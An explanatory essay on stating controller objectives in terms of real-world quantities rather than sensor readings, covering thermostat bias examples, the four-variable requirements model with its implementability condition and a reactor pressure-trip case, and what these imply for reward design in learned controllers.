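# Defining the objectives of learned controllers by the quantities they must control, not the signals they monitor

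## Quantities in the world, sensor readings and the objective of a controller

A thermostat is a simple controller, a device that acts on part of the world to bring a quantity to a desired value and hold it there. It controls the temperature of a room but can't access that temperature directly, so it relies on a reading from a sensor on the wall. Its designer can state the objective as keeping the room at 20 degrees or as keeping the reading at 20 degrees. These objectives are equivalent when the sensor is accurate and well placed, but otherwise the thermostat can hold the reading at exactly 20 degrees while the room is warmer or colder.

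Engineers who write requirements for aircraft, reactors and medical equipment have worked on the difference between quantities in the world and sensor readings since at least the early 1990s, and they have exact ways of writing it down. The difference matters again for learned controllers, whose rule for choosing actions comes from training. Training usually maximises a numerical score, which a computer has to calculate from the data it has.

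Thompson, Whalen and Heimdahl (2000), in *Requirements Capture and Evaluation in Nimbus*, divide a system of this kind into a physical process, sensors that measure it, software that computes a command, and actuators that carry out the command. The environment is the part of the world that the device is there to affect. For the thermostat, this is the air in the room, together with the walls, windows and people that warm or cool it. The sensor might be a component whose electrical resistance changes with temperature, and the reading is the value the software receives from it. The software compares the reading with the setpoint, which is the value the user has set, and the actuator, here a heater, turns the software's command into heat.

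### A sensor beside a lamp

Suppose the setpoint is 20 degrees Celsius, and a lamp next to the sensor makes every reading 2 degrees higher than the temperature of the room. Suppose also that the controller has integral action, which means that it adds up the error over time and keeps correcting until the total stops growing. Boyd, in *Integral action*, a lecture for engineering students at Stanford, writes the usual form as

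$$u(t) = k_p\,e(t) + k_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau$$

where $u$ is the command to the heater and $e$ is the error, the setpoint minus the reading. The constants $k_p$ and $k_i$ set how strongly the controller responds to the present error and to the accumulated one.

The room starts at 15 degrees. The reading is 17 and the error is 3, so the total grows and the heater's output rises. When the room reaches 18 degrees, the reading is 20 and the error is zero. The temperature may overshoot for a while, but above 18 degrees the error is negative and the total shrinks, and below 18 it grows again. The heating can stay constant only when the room is at 18 degrees, so the loop settles there, with a reading of 20.

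Åström (2020), in *Feedback Fundamentals*, a set of lecture slides from Lund University, shows by contradiction that if a loop with integral action is stable, its error at equilibrium must be zero, since any other constant error would keep the integral changing. The proof holds for both linear and nonlinear systems. But the error is the difference between the setpoint and the sensor reading, so the proof does not involve the room's true temperature.

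Åström's slides also give the means of working out where the missing 2 degrees go. They write $x$ for the quantity itself, $n$ for the error of measurement and $y = x + n$ for the reading. If $P$ stands for the response of the room to the heater and $C$ for the controller, a measurement error $n$ changes the two by

$$\Delta x = -\frac{PC}{1+PC}\,n, \qquad \Delta y = \frac{1}{1+PC}\,n.$$

For a constant error, integral action makes $PC$ infinite. The first fraction becomes one and the second becomes zero, so the room's temperature shifts by the full 2 degrees in the wrong direction while the reading stays the same. The two fractions add up to one for any controller, so any share of the sensor's error that feedback removes from the reading becomes an error in the room's temperature.

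This also holds without integral action, though less completely. Stanford University's *Feedback control systems* analyzes a heated plate with a target of 150 °F and a controller that multiplies the error by a gain of 10. A stray 5 watts of heat, which would warm the plate by 5 °F without feedback, warms it by 0.45 °F with feedback. In the lecture's other cases, feedback also deals with changes in the surrounding temperature and the plate's thermal resistance. Adding a thermometer that reads 2 °F high to the same equations makes the plate settle 1.8 °F too cold. A higher gain controls the reading better but passes more of the thermometer's error on to the plate. At a gain of 100, the effect of the stray heat falls to 0.05 °F, while the effect of the thermometer's error rises to 1.98 °F.

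Many textbook diagrams do not distinguish the quantity from the reading, which makes the difference easy to miss. The Stanford lecture on the heated plate labels a single signal $y$ as both the output of the process and the sensor signal. Boyd shows that integral action cancels any constant disturbance added to the output. In a diagram with only one $y$, however, a lamp beside the sensor looks like such a disturbance, and the controller cancels its effect on the reading by cooling the room.

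By contrast, if a faulty heater always delivers 100 watts less than commanded, the shortfall shows up in the reading and integral action corrects for it. *Surprisingly Nostalgic* (IEEE Control Systems Magazine, 2007) introduces an article on loops with both an unknown actuator offset and an unknown sensor bias, and remarks that integral control is "only part of the story". Feedback can correct for the actuator's offset because the sensor measures its effect, but nothing in the loop measures the sensor's bias. The thermostat's log would show a steady 20 degrees all evening. If a guest switched the lamp off, the log would show a brief dip and a recovery as the room warmed from 18 degrees to 20.

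A thermostat's reading can differ from the temperature in the rooms it controls. CBS News' *Don't Place Lamps Or Televisions Near Thermostat* warns that heat from these appliances can keep an air conditioner running longer than necessary. The U.S. Department of Energy advises placing a thermostat on an interior wall away from sunlight, draughts, doorways and windows, and warns that a badly placed one can give "ghost readings". The University of California, Davis' *An Unideal Spot For a Thermostat* describes a less obvious case, in which one hallway thermostat governed the heating and cooling of seven offices. Cooling the hallway took a lot of air, most of which went into the offices and made the people there cold. The sensor may well have been accurate, but it measured the temperature of the hallway, where nobody was sitting. Staff asked for the thermostat to be moved into one of the offices,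 which is an improvement, though a reading from one office is still only a proxy for the temperature in the other six.

### Two meanings of "controlled variable"

Two groups of engineers mean different things by "controlled variable", the obvious name for the quantity the objective is about.

In control engineering, the controlled variable is the variable "that the control system attempts to keep at the set point value", according to NIST's *Controlled Variable*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, has separate entries for related quantities. The feedback variable is the signal returned for comparison with the setpoint, and it represents the controlled variable, according to Electropedia's *feedback variable* (2013). Electropedia's *manipulated variable* (2013) covers the controller's output,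 which is the input to the process.

Requirements engineers mostly take the term "controlled variable" from David Parnas and Jan Madey, whose four-variable model relates quantities in the environment to the inputs and outputs of software. Parnas and Madey (1995), in *Functional documents for computer systems*, call a quantity monitored if the user wants the system to measure it, and controlled if the system is intended to control its value. This definition of a controlled quantity is broad enough to cover the temperature of a room. In use it has become narrower, because the model connects the software's outputs to the controlled variables through the actuators, which makes the quantities that the actuators set the natural candidates.

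Lempia and Miller (2009), in *Requirements Engineering Management Handbook*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration, make the narrow reading a rule. They advise that controlled variables should be those that the system can control directly. In their main example, the thermostat of an incubator for newborn babies, the controlled variable is the command that turns the heat source on or off. They class the air temperature as a monitored variable rather than a controlled one, because the thermostat affects it only through the heat source. Yet the first goal that the handbook lists for the device is to keep the infant at a safe and comfortable temperature. The command affects the infant's temperature in two physical steps, from heater to air and from air to infant, and the thermostat measures only the air temperature.

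The two senses of "controlled variable" are easy to mix up, even for specialists. Thompson, Whalen and Heimdahl wrote formal requirements for a system that controls the lights in an office building. Their text gives the light level in a room as an example of a controlled variable, but their table of variables lists it as monitored and lists the intensities of two banks of lamps as controlled. Each choice fits one of the two senses, because the occupants care about the light level, which depends on daylight as well as on the lamps, while the system can set the lamps.

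| In the thermostat | Control engineering | Four-variable model, as the handbook applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature of the room | Controlled variable | Monitored variable |
| Number that reaches the software | Feedback variable | Input variable |
| What the system sets directly, such as the heater's state | Manipulated variable | Controlled variable |

A quantity can also be both monitored and controlled. Parnas and Madey allow for this, and ask whoever writes the document to state that the two values are equal. The room's temperature is such a quantity in their broad sense, since the thermostat has to both measure and regulate it.

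From here on, "controlled variable" means an environmental quantity that the objective requires to be in a certain state, which is close to how control engineers use the term. Parnas's narrower sense, a quantity that the system sets through its actuators, is always labelled as his. A monitored variable is an environmental quantity that the system is meant to sense, such as the true temperature of the air, not the sensor's reading of it.

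Even the control engineer's term "controlled variable" is somewhat ambiguous, because a loop often regulates one quantity in order to control another. Electropedia (2013) calls the second quantity, which the task specifies, the *final controlled variable*. It must depend in some way on the controlled variable but need not be part of the loop. In the entry's example, a plant must mix two substances in fixed proportions. Nobody can measure the proportions directly, so the loop regulates density or electrical conductivity instead. Such arrangements are common in industry. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla et al., 2024) describes product qualities that a plant must control continuously but that are too difficult or expensive to measure online. Engineers estimate them from easier measurements with a mathematical model called a "soft sensor". An error in the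 model can make the estimate wrong even when every instrument works.

Parnas and Madey disagree with Lempia and Miller about which of these quantities belong in a written requirement. In a footnote, Parnas and Madey concede that a system often cannot monitor or control exactly the variables its user cares about, but they still recommend writing the document in terms of those variables because the result is usually clearest and simplest. Lempia and Miller want monitored variables to be what the system directly senses. Their example is a device that works out an aircraft's altitude from several sources. They argue that listing the true altitude as a monitored variable would make no sense, since finding it is the device's whole job, and that each source's estimate should be a monitored variable instead. Some of this disagreement is only about where to draw the boundary of the system, but there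 is also a real trade-off. A requirement about the true altitude states what the pilot needs, but no test that uses only the device's own inputs can confirm that it is met. Such a test can confirm a requirement about the estimates, but the device could meet that requirement while the aircraft was at some other height.

### States, observations and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a program, the agent, by giving it a numerical score for what it does. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes the standard loop. At every step the agent takes an action that depends on the state of the environment, the environment moves to a new state, and a number called the reward comes back. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, often with a discount factor $\gamma$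 between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return. For a learned thermostat, the action is a heater setting, and the reward might fall by one point for every degree away from 20.

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?* (2024) defines one by a set of states, with some marked as starting states and others as goals, a set of actions, a function that gives the probability of each next state, and a function that assigns a reward to each state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the earlier history adds nothing. (Writers on reinforcement learning often count everything outside the agent as environment, its sensors included. The narrower meaning, which leaves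 the sensors out, is the more useful one here.)

A thermostat receives a sensor reading rather than the state itself. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), this reading is called an observation, and the model specifies how likely each observation is in each state. For example, when the state is "room at 18 degrees, lamp on", the thermostat's observation is 20 degrees. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that the agent has to rely on the history of its actions and observations because many states may produce the same observation.

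The reward in this model usually depends on the state. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a random quantity that depends on the state and the action. In *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011), it depends on the transition from one state to the next, although the agent's action can depend only on past observations and actions. Under the standard theory, an agent that controls a room's temperature is therefore scored on the actual temperature but sees only the thermometer reading. This correctly expresses what the designer wants, but it doesn't specify who calculates the reward.

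In a simulation this is easy, because the programmer can read the true temperature from the simulator's memory, but in a real building the reward has to come from a measurement. In *Hidden Markov Model Estimation-Based Q-learning for Partially Observable Markov Decision Process* (2018), the agent observes, acts, and then receives a reward that depends on the hidden state, plus random noise with an average of zero. This noise averages out over many steps, but the lamp's 2-degree error would not. More importantly, supplying such a reward for a thermostat would require a second, better thermometer, and the reward would then itself be a measurement of the room.

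Other definitions bring the theory closer to what a deployed system can do. *Causal Reinforcement Learning using Observational and Interventional Data* (2021) makes the reward a function of the observation, so any working system could compute it. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* keeps a reward that depends on the environment, but the agent receives it only some of the time, for instance in areas with the right instruments. The paper notes that earlier work had applied partial observability to states but not to the reward.

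The definition of the reward determines which policy scores higher. In the room with the lamp, suppose one policy heats until the reading is 20, which leaves the room at 18, and another heats until the reading is 22, which leaves the room at 20. Both are scored once a minute for an hour after they have settled, and lose one point per degree of distance from 20. If the reward depends on the reading, the first policy earns 0 and the second earns minus 120, and these totals are swapped if it depends on the room's temperature. A training process that correctly maximises return will therefore favour the cold room under the first definition and the comfortable room under the second.

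An objective for this thermostat could mention the heater's output, the sensor's reading, the air temperature around the sensor, the air temperature where people sit, or those people's comfort. The software has direct or nearly direct access to the heater's output and the reading, while the occupants care about their comfort and the temperature where they sit. Which of these quantities should the objective mention, and what follows from the choice?

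## The four-variable model and when a requirement can be met

In the four-variable model, engineers state the objective in terms of quantities in the environment and describe the sensors, software and actuators separately. They can then work out, before writing or training a controller, whether any controller could meet the objective with those sensors and actuators.

The model grew out of work on military aircraft. *Implementability of requirements in the four-variable model* (Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum, 2015) traces its use to 1978, when a program at the US Naval Research Laboratory specified the flight software of the Navy's A-7 aircraft. Parnas later refined the A-7 method with two colleagues, and *Documentation of requirements for computer systems* (van Schouwen, Parnas and Madey, 1993) illustrated the result with a system that monitors a water level. *The Consortium Requirements Engineering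 Method* (Faulk, Kirby and colleagues, 1991) combined Parnas's relations with an existing method for real-time systems, for use by a consortium of companies. *Applying the SCR Requirements Method to the Light Control Case Study* (Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj, 2000) reports that Lockheed applied the Navy's method in 1994 to the C-130J aircraft's flight program, which has more than 250,000 lines of code. In the 1990s, engineers also used the model to redesign the shutdown software of the Darlington nuclear power plant in Ontario. Lempia and Miller's 2009 handbook for the US aviation regulator also builds on the model.

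### Four sets of values and five relations

Each of the "four variables" is a group of variables. The set $M$ holds the possible values of the monitored variables, such as the true air temperature. $I$ holds the possible values of the input variables, which are the readings that reach the software. $O$ holds the values the software can write to its outputs. $C$ holds the possible values of the controlled variables in Parnas's sense, such as the state of the thermostat's heater.

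Five relations connect these sets. According to Patcas and colleagues, different people write them.

| Relation | Connects | Content | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAT (for "nature") | $M$ and $C$ | What physics and existing equipment allow | Domain experts and control engineers |
| REQ | $M$ and $C$ | What the finished system should bring about | Domain experts and control engineers |
| IN | $M$ and $I$ | Which readings each state of the environment can produce | System designers |
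| SOF | $I$ and $O$ | What the software does with each reading | Software engineers |
| OUT | $O$ and $C$ | What the actuators do with each output | System designers |

A relation is a set of pairs. Unlike a function, it can pair one value with several others, which is necessary for describing real sensors. Patcas and colleagues give the example of a converter that turns a voltage $m$ between 0 and 5 volts into a whole number $i$ by the rule $i = \lfloor m \cdot 2^8/5 \rfloor$, where the brackets mean rounding down. A perfect converter turns 2.49 volts into 127, but one with an error of up to 0.02 volts may turn it into 126, 127 or 128. A reading of 127 may also come from 2.47, 2.49 or 2.51 volts, and software that receives it cannot determine which.

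NAT and REQ are usually relations for other reasons. Parnas and Madey point out that if NAT allowed only one value of the controlled quantities for each value of the monitored ones, the computer could not change the controlled quantities without changing the monitored ones. REQ usually allows several values because people can tolerate small errors. If NAT contains no pair for some state of the environment, designers may assume that this state never occurs.

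### Why REQ leaves out the sensors

REQ relates $M$ to $C$ directly and contains no readings. Parnas and Madey want a black-box description of the system that applies equally well to a device built from relays and analogue parts and to one with a computer inside. Thompson and colleagues add that, during maintenance, sensors and actuators change when new hardware comes out, while requirements change when users' needs do. If a requirement referred to the sensor's number format, engineers would have to rewrite it for a new sensor even though nobody's needs had changed.

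Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj first write REQ as if the system had perfect information about the monitored quantities, then add timing limits and tolerances. This order separates what the users want from how much of it the hardware can deliver.

The software still has to start from readings, so Steven Miller, then at the avionics company Rockwell Collins, proposed splitting SOF into three parts, as Thompson and colleagues describe. The first part, $IN^{-1}$, estimates the monitored quantities from the readings. The middle part applies the same rule as REQ to these estimates. The last part, $OUT^{-1}$, translates the result into actuator commands. When a sensor changes, only $IN^{-1}$ has to change.

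The incubator thermostat in the handbook by Lempia and Miller illustrates the reconstruction. The hardware delivers the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit multiplied by 256, so the software divides by 256, and a reading of 25,600 becomes 100.0 °F. The hardware may be off by 20 counts either way, or about 0.08 °F. The designers assume that the temperature lies between 68 and 105 °F, so the software marks any reading outside that range as invalid. A wider range would make electrical noise less likely to shut the thermostat down, but it would also let the incubator run at a dangerous temperature. The handbook therefore tells engineers to report choices like this range to whoever assesses the system's safety.

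Reconstruction can also mean inferring one physical quantity from another. In the fuel-tank example of Faulk and colleagues, the monitored variable is the fuel level, which has to be inferred from the pressure difference that the sensor measures.

The notation $IN^{-1}$ suggests an exact inverse, which rarely exists. When several states can produce the same reading, the software has to choose one estimate of the state. State estimation is the study of how to do this well. If the estimate is wrong, the middle part of the software correctly carries out the requirement for a state that the environment is not in.

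### The original conditions and their gaps

Given all five relations, engineers can ask whether the requirement makes sense physically and whether a given piece of software meets it. Parnas and Madey proposed a test for each. Write $\mathrm{dom}(R)$ for the domain of a relation $R$, the set of states for which it contains at least one pair. REQ is feasible if

$$\mathrm{dom}(NAT) \subseteq \mathrm{dom}(REQ)$$

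$$\mathrm{dom}(REQ \cap NAT) = \mathrm{dom}(REQ) \cap \mathrm{dom}(NAT).$$

The first line means that REQ covers every state that can occur. The second means that for each state covered by both relations, at least one response is both permitted by REQ and physically possible. The software is then acceptable if

$$NAT \cap (IN \,;\, SOF \,;\, OUT) \subseteq REQ,$$

where the semicolon chains relations together. A pair $(m,c)$ belongs to the chain if some path leads from the state $m$ through a reading and an output to the result $c$. In words, everything that the whole system can do and that nature allows must be something that REQ permits.

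Patcas and colleagues show that these tests let through systems that no engineer would accept. In one case, suppose an autopilot's REQ permits a climb of 2,000 or 9,000 feet per minute in some state, but the aircraft can manage only 2,000. REQ passes as feasible because one of its two options is possible. If the software always commands 9,000, the intersection with NAT removes this impossible pair and leaves nothing to compare with REQ, so the software counts as acceptable. An earlier version of the work, *From System Requirements to Software Requirements in the Four-Variable Model* (Patcas, Lawford and Maibaum, 2013), credits Gunter and colleagues with noticing in 2000 that the conditions admit specifications that conflict with the physical environment.

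Software that does nothing also meets the condition, so a reactor shutdown system that never responded to anything would pass. If SOF contains no pairs, the chain contains none either, and the empty set is a subset of every set.

A subtler failure involves software that works only some of the time. Patcas and colleagues return to the converter with an error of 0.02 volts and suppose that the system must output twice the voltage it receives, within 0.04 volts. NAT guarantees that the voltage never exceeds 2.49, which a perfect converter would turn into 127. Twice 127 is 254, so a designer stores the result in eight bits, which can hold numbers up to 255. But at 2.49 volts the real converter sometimes delivers 128, and doubling that gives 256, which overflows and makes the program crash or produce a wrong value. The acceptability condition doesn't rule this out, because chaining relations in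 the usual way keeps the paths that reach a result and drops those that don't. The readings 126 and 127 lead to good outputs, so the pair for 2.49 volts still meets the condition.

Computer scientists call such an interpretation of the relations "angelic", since it works only if some benevolent force always picks the good path. Software cannot control which value the converter delivers. Patcas and colleagues therefore switch to a "demonic" interpretation, in which anything that can go wrong counts as going wrong. Under this interpretation, REQ is feasible only if it covers every state that nature allows and permits nothing impossible in any of them. The system is acceptable only if, for every state that REQ covers, every path through sensor, software and actuator leads to a result that REQ permits. These conditions rule out the impossible climb, the idle shutdown system and the overflow.

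### When acceptable software exists

Engineers usually fix REQ, IN and OUT before the software exists, so they would like to know whether there is any acceptable SOF to be found. Patcas and colleagues prove a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. For a reading $i$, let $S(i)$ be the set of all states covered by REQ that could have produced it:

$$S(i) = \{\, m \in \mathrm{dom}(REQ) : (m,i) \in IN \,\}.$$

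If REQ is feasible, acceptable software exists exactly when the sensors deliver some reading for every state that REQ covers, $\mathrm{dom}(REQ) \subseteq \mathrm{dom}(IN)$, and when for every reading $i$ that these states can produce

$$\exists\, o \in \mathrm{dom}(OUT)\;\; \forall\, c \in OUT(o)\;\; \forall\, m \in S(i):\; (m,c) \in REQ.$$

Here $OUT(o)$ is the set of results that the actuators may produce from the output $o$. For every reading, there must be a single output that is right for all the states that could have produced the reading, whatever result the actuators produce from that output within their tolerances.

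This condition is necessary because the software receives only $i$, which could have come from any state in $S(i)$. If every available output is wrong for at least one of those states, whichever output the software produces will violate REQ when such a state occurs. The condition is also sufficient, because if a suitable output exists for every reading, a programmer can list one for each.

In the converter example, suppose REQ demands a different exact result for each of the voltages 2.47, 2.49 and 2.51. All three can produce the reading 127, and no output is right for more than one of them, so no acceptable software exists. The usual remedy is to loosen REQ until neighbouring voltages share a permitted result.

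Sensors and actuators have to pass the test together, because a sensor and an actuator that each pass separately can fail as a pair. Patcas and colleagues prove this with an abstract example, which a heater can illustrate. Suppose a sensor gives the same reading in two states of a room. The requirement allows the heater to be off or on low in the milder state, and on low or high in the colder one. If the heater has all three settings, the software can choose low in both states. If the heater has only "off" and "high" but the sensors are perfect, the software can choose "off" in the milder state and "high" in the colder one. But with the ambiguous sensor and the two-setting heater, the software cannot tell the states apart, and neither setting is right for both.

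Checking the condition in full means finding, for each reading, all the outputs that pass. The resulting set of reading-output pairs is the least restrictive specification of the software, so any program that always picks from it is acceptable. Patcas and colleagues suggest using this set as the software's requirements, which the four-variable model otherwise leaves implicit. When there are too many states to list the pairs case by case, or infinitely many, engineers have to reason about the set with a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

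### A reactor pressure trip

Patcas and colleagues illustrate the condition with a computer in a nuclear shutdown system that monitors a pressure signal and "trips", or starts a shutdown, when the signal is too high. It must trip at 2450 units or more and must not be tripped at 2400 or less. Between these setpoints it must keep its previous state, so that small fluctuations in the signal do not switch it back and forth, as they could with a single threshold. The monitored variables are therefore the pressure signal and the previous trip state.

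An analogue-to-digital converter turns the signal $p$ into a whole number. Between 0 and 5000 units it rounds down and may then be off by as much as 5 in either direction:

$$\max(0, \lfloor p \rfloor - 5) \;\le\; i \;\le\; \lfloor p \rfloor + 5.$$

The software also receives the previous trip state, which the model treats as free of error.

Suppose the reading is 2395 and the system is tripped. The signal could be anything from 2390 up to, but not including, 2401. REQ requires the trip to be cancelled if the signal is 2400 or less, and to stay in place if it is higher. The software has to do one or the other, and either choice is wrong for part of the range, so no program can meet this requirement with this converter.

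The same conflict arises for every reading from 2395 to 2405 when the system is tripped. The range includes 2405 because the signal could then be exactly 2400, the only value consistent with that reading that requires cancelling the trip. When the system is not tripped, these readings cause no conflict, because "not tripped" and "unchanged" then mean the same thing. Around the upper setpoint, readings from 2445 to 2454 are ambiguous only when the system is not tripped, because the signal may be just below 2450, where nothing should change, or at 2450 or above, where the reactor must shut down.

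A better converter would shrink these ranges, but any error at all around a sharp setpoint leaves some readings ambiguous. So Patcas and colleagues relax the requirement. At each setpoint they could permit either response just below it, just above it, or on both sides. That gives nine combinations, of which they work out one:

| Signal | Original requirement | Relaxed requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2390 | Not tripped | Not tripped |
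| 2390 to 2400 | Not tripped | Not tripped or unchanged |
| Above 2400, below 2450 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 2450 to just below 2460 | Tripped | Unchanged or tripped |
| 2460 and above | Tripped | Tripped |

The relaxed requirement passes the test, which also determines what the software must do. The software must output "not tripped" for readings below 2395, keep the previous state for readings from 2395 to 2454, and trip for readings of 2455 or above.

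These thresholds follow from the ranges. A reading of 2394 means the signal is at least 2389 and below 2400, and "not tripped" is permitted throughout that range. A reading of 2395 may come from a signal slightly above 2400, where the state must not change, so the software has to keep the state. The relaxed requirement now also permits this between 2390 and 2400. A reading of 2455 means the signal is at least 2450, where tripping is always allowed, and it may be above 2460, where tripping is compulsory. Patcas and colleagues checked the analysis with the proof assistant Coq and found that if either tolerance range were any narrower, the requirement would fail the test again.

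Mathematics alone cannot determine which relaxation is wise. In the version Patcas and colleagues work out, a signal of 2459 can produce a reading of 2454, and the reactor keeps running 9 units above the original setpoint. The alternative at the upper setpoint would permit an early trip from 2440. The software would then trip at readings of 2445 and above, so every signal of 2450 or more would shut the reactor down, but signals between 2440 and 2450 would occasionally cause an unnecessary shutdown. Both versions pass the test and change the requirement by the same amount, but the second is safer for a reactor. They note that the client and the domain experts would have to approve the tolerances.

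### What lies outside the model

The monitored variable in the requirement is named "pressure", but Patcas and colleagues define it as the voltage that the pressure sensor produces, so IN describes only the converter. The model, and therefore the proof, does not cover any mismatch between this voltage and the pressure in the reactor.

Suppose the sensor has drifted and its signal is 60 units too low. At a true pressure of 2500, the signal is 2440, the reading is between 2435 and 2445, and the software correctly leaves the system untripped. The system satisfies REQ and the Coq proof remains valid, even though the reactor is 50 units above the level at which it should have shut down. Lempia and Miller draw the same boundary in the handbook's incubator example, where they define the current temperature as the value the temperature sensor produces. They note in a footnote that the sensor may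 add its own error.

The theory doesn't require this choice. Engineers could make the true pressure the monitored variable and extend IN to cover the sensor as well as the converter. The test would then include the sensor's error. If the sensor could be off by 20 units either way, the total error would be 25 instead of 5, and the range of tolerance at each setpoint would grow from about 10 units to about 50. If the sensor could fail so that any pressure might produce any signal, $S(i)$ would contain every pressure for every reading, and no software would pass. Making the voltage the monitored variable avoids this result, but someone then has to establish separately that the voltage follows the pressure.

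The light-control study by Thompson and colleagues shows how classifying a variable as monitored or controlled can change what a requirement is about. Their text describes the light level as controlled, but their table lists it as monitored, and the formal requirement treats it as monitored. Under that requirement, the system compares the light level with the level the occupant has chosen and, if the two differ, brightens or dims the lamps by a small step, then checks again. Thompson and colleagues expect the room to reach the chosen level eventually, and usually it will, but the requirement is about how the lamps respond to the light. If half the bulbs had burnt out, the system could turn the lamps up to their maximum, as specified, and leave the room too dark.

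The study also includes a sensor arrangement that the implementability test would reject. The original problem description called for calculating the light in each room from one outdoor sensor and the lamp settings. Thompson and colleagues found this unacceptable because the occupant may close the blinds or cover the window with paper, a desk lamp may be on, and the angle of the sun changes through the day and the year. Heitmeyer and Bharadwaj, who specified the same building, kept the outdoor sensor and assumed that it could be combined with other information to estimate the natural light indoors. Their requirement has the lamps supply the difference between the chosen level and the natural light. Suppose the occupant wants 500 lux, and the sun brings in 400 lux with the blinds open and none with them closed. The lamps should provide 100 lux in the first case and 500 lux in the second, but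 the outdoor reading is the same in both, so a controller without information about the blinds cannot produce the right output in both cases.

Thompson and colleagues instead put a light sensor in every room, which removes this ambiguity but leaves a smaller one. Each sensor measures the light where it hangs, which may not match the light in the rest of the room if the sensor is blocked or very close to a lamp. Their specification converts the sensor's value into the light level with a scaling factor of 1, so the two are equal by definition in the model.

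### What this means for learned controllers

A trained policy that chooses its output from the current reading is one possible SOF. The theorem covers every possible SOF, so if a requirement fails the test, no training can produce a controller that meets it, even with more data, a larger network or a longer training run. Choosing at random does not help either, because when a reading is ambiguous, every output the policy might pick is wrong for at least one of the states consistent with that reading.

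A perfect reward would not change this. Suppose designers train the thermostat beside the lamp in a simulator that scores the room's true temperature, and the heater must run at full power when the room is at 18 degrees but not when it is at 20. A reading of 20 can mean a room at 20 degrees with the lamp off or a room at 18 degrees with the lamp on. The simulator penalises the policy correctly in both cases, but the policy receives the same reading. If the lamp was on in only a tenth of the training episodes, the policy with the highest expected return would probably treat the reading as accurate, and the room would be cold whenever the lamp was on. The problem lies with the sensors, because scoring the right quantity during training does not give the controller enough information to act on it.

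The test, however, counts a state as possible no matter how rare it is, so one unusual combination of lamp, blinds and sensor fault can make a requirement fail. A controller that fails the test may still do the right thing on almost every day of the year, but there is no guarantee that it always will. Engineers can restore the guarantee by declaring the rare state impossible in NAT or in IN, but it then holds only as long as that declaration is true. They can also relax the requirement or change the sensors, as in the pressure trip and the light-control study. Actuators with more suitable settings can help too, as with the heater.

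Passing the test shows that an acceptable SOF exists, and the proof shows how to write one down, but this does not guarantee that training will find it. A related property in requirements engineering, realizability, concerns whether a particular agent can meet a goal using only the variables it monitors and controls.

### Readings as histories

So far the software has had only the current reading, plus the previous trip state in the reactor example. Many learned controllers also have memory, which the four-variable model can represent. Parnas and Madey define the variables as functions of time, so an element of $M$ is a whole history of the environment and an element of $I$ is the whole record of readings. Patcas and colleagues make no assumption about what the four sets contain, so the condition keeps its form. $S(i)$ becomes the set of all histories of the environment that could have produced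 the entire record.

A record of readings over time usually rules out more possibilities than a single reading does. In the light-control study, the software infers whether a room is occupied from a motion detector and a contact on the door. Thompson and colleagues found that the current readings are not enough to tell. If the detector reports motion while the door is closed, and the room was occupied a moment ago, someone is still there. If the room was empty a moment ago and the door has stayed closed, nobody can have come in, so a sensor must be faulty. The readings are the same in both cases, but the system should treat the room as occupied in the first and report a malfunction in the second, which it can do if its software remembers the previous state.

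NAT also becomes more informative, because it can now limit how fast quantities change. Lempia and Miller assume that a closed incubator warms or cools by at most 1 °F per minute. If the temperature reading rose by 2 °F within a few seconds, the air could not have caused the jump. A controller that kept its past readings could conclude that something had happened to the sensor, while one with only the latest reading would turn the heat down.

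Every sensor and actuator has some delay, so no system can meet a requirement to respond at the very instant a quantity crosses a threshold. REQ therefore needs a tolerance in time as well as in value. For the incubator, Lempia and Miller allow 6 seconds for switching the heat source, because at 1 °F per minute the temperature changes by no more than 0.1 °F in that time, which is the accuracy they require of the sensor.

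When the condition is applied to complete records, it requires an output history that suits the whole record of readings, including readings that have not arrived yet. A real controller has to choose its output at each moment from the readings so far. The condition can therefore hold even when no controller can meet the requirement, because the only suitable outputs might depend on future readings. If the condition fails, there is still no controller that can meet the requirement. Patcas and colleagues leave adding timing constraints to later research.

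Memory does not remove every ambiguity. If someone switches on the lamp beside the thermostat during the evening, the reading jumps faster than the air in a room is likely to warm, and a controller with memory could learn to discount the jump. If the lamp was already on when the controller started, the record contains no jump. The controller then can't distinguish a room at 18 degrees with the lamp on from a room at 20 with the lamp off, however long it runs, unless it has other evidence, such as how much heat the room needs at a known outdoor temperature.

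## Requirements about the world, specifications about signals, and the assumptions between them

In the reactor example, the proof covered the step from the voltage to the trip, but someone still had to establish that the voltage followed the pressure. In papers from the early 1990s to 2000, the software researchers Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how to state such a claim and where it belongs in an argument that a system will do its job. They held that requirements concern only the world outside the computer, the environment, which in Zave's words is "not the most important thing--it is the only thing".

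### World and machine

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, which is a computer running the program that developers will write, from the part of the world around it. For a lift controller, that part of the world includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. (Jackson calls all of this the environment and includes the sensors. Here "environment" keeps its narrower meaning, without the sensors, and "world" is the wider term.)

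The machine and the world affect each other only through shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. Switching on the lift motor is an event in both the program and the motor. When the car approaches floor 2, a sensor in the shaft and a bit in the machine's memory both turn on. The machine controls the motor switch, and the world controls the sensor. Other events happen only in the machine or only in the world. For example, if a passenger gets tired of waiting and takes the stairs, nothing changes in the machine.

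The people who order a lift mostly care about things the machine can't directly sense or set, such as where the car stops. The machine can still control these because the world behaves in regular ways. In Jackson's example, the sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after its motor goes off. A program that switches the motor off as soon as the sensor turns on stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor, even though the program contains no distances. If wear increased the stopping distance to 12 inches, the same program would stop the car 3.75 inches too high.

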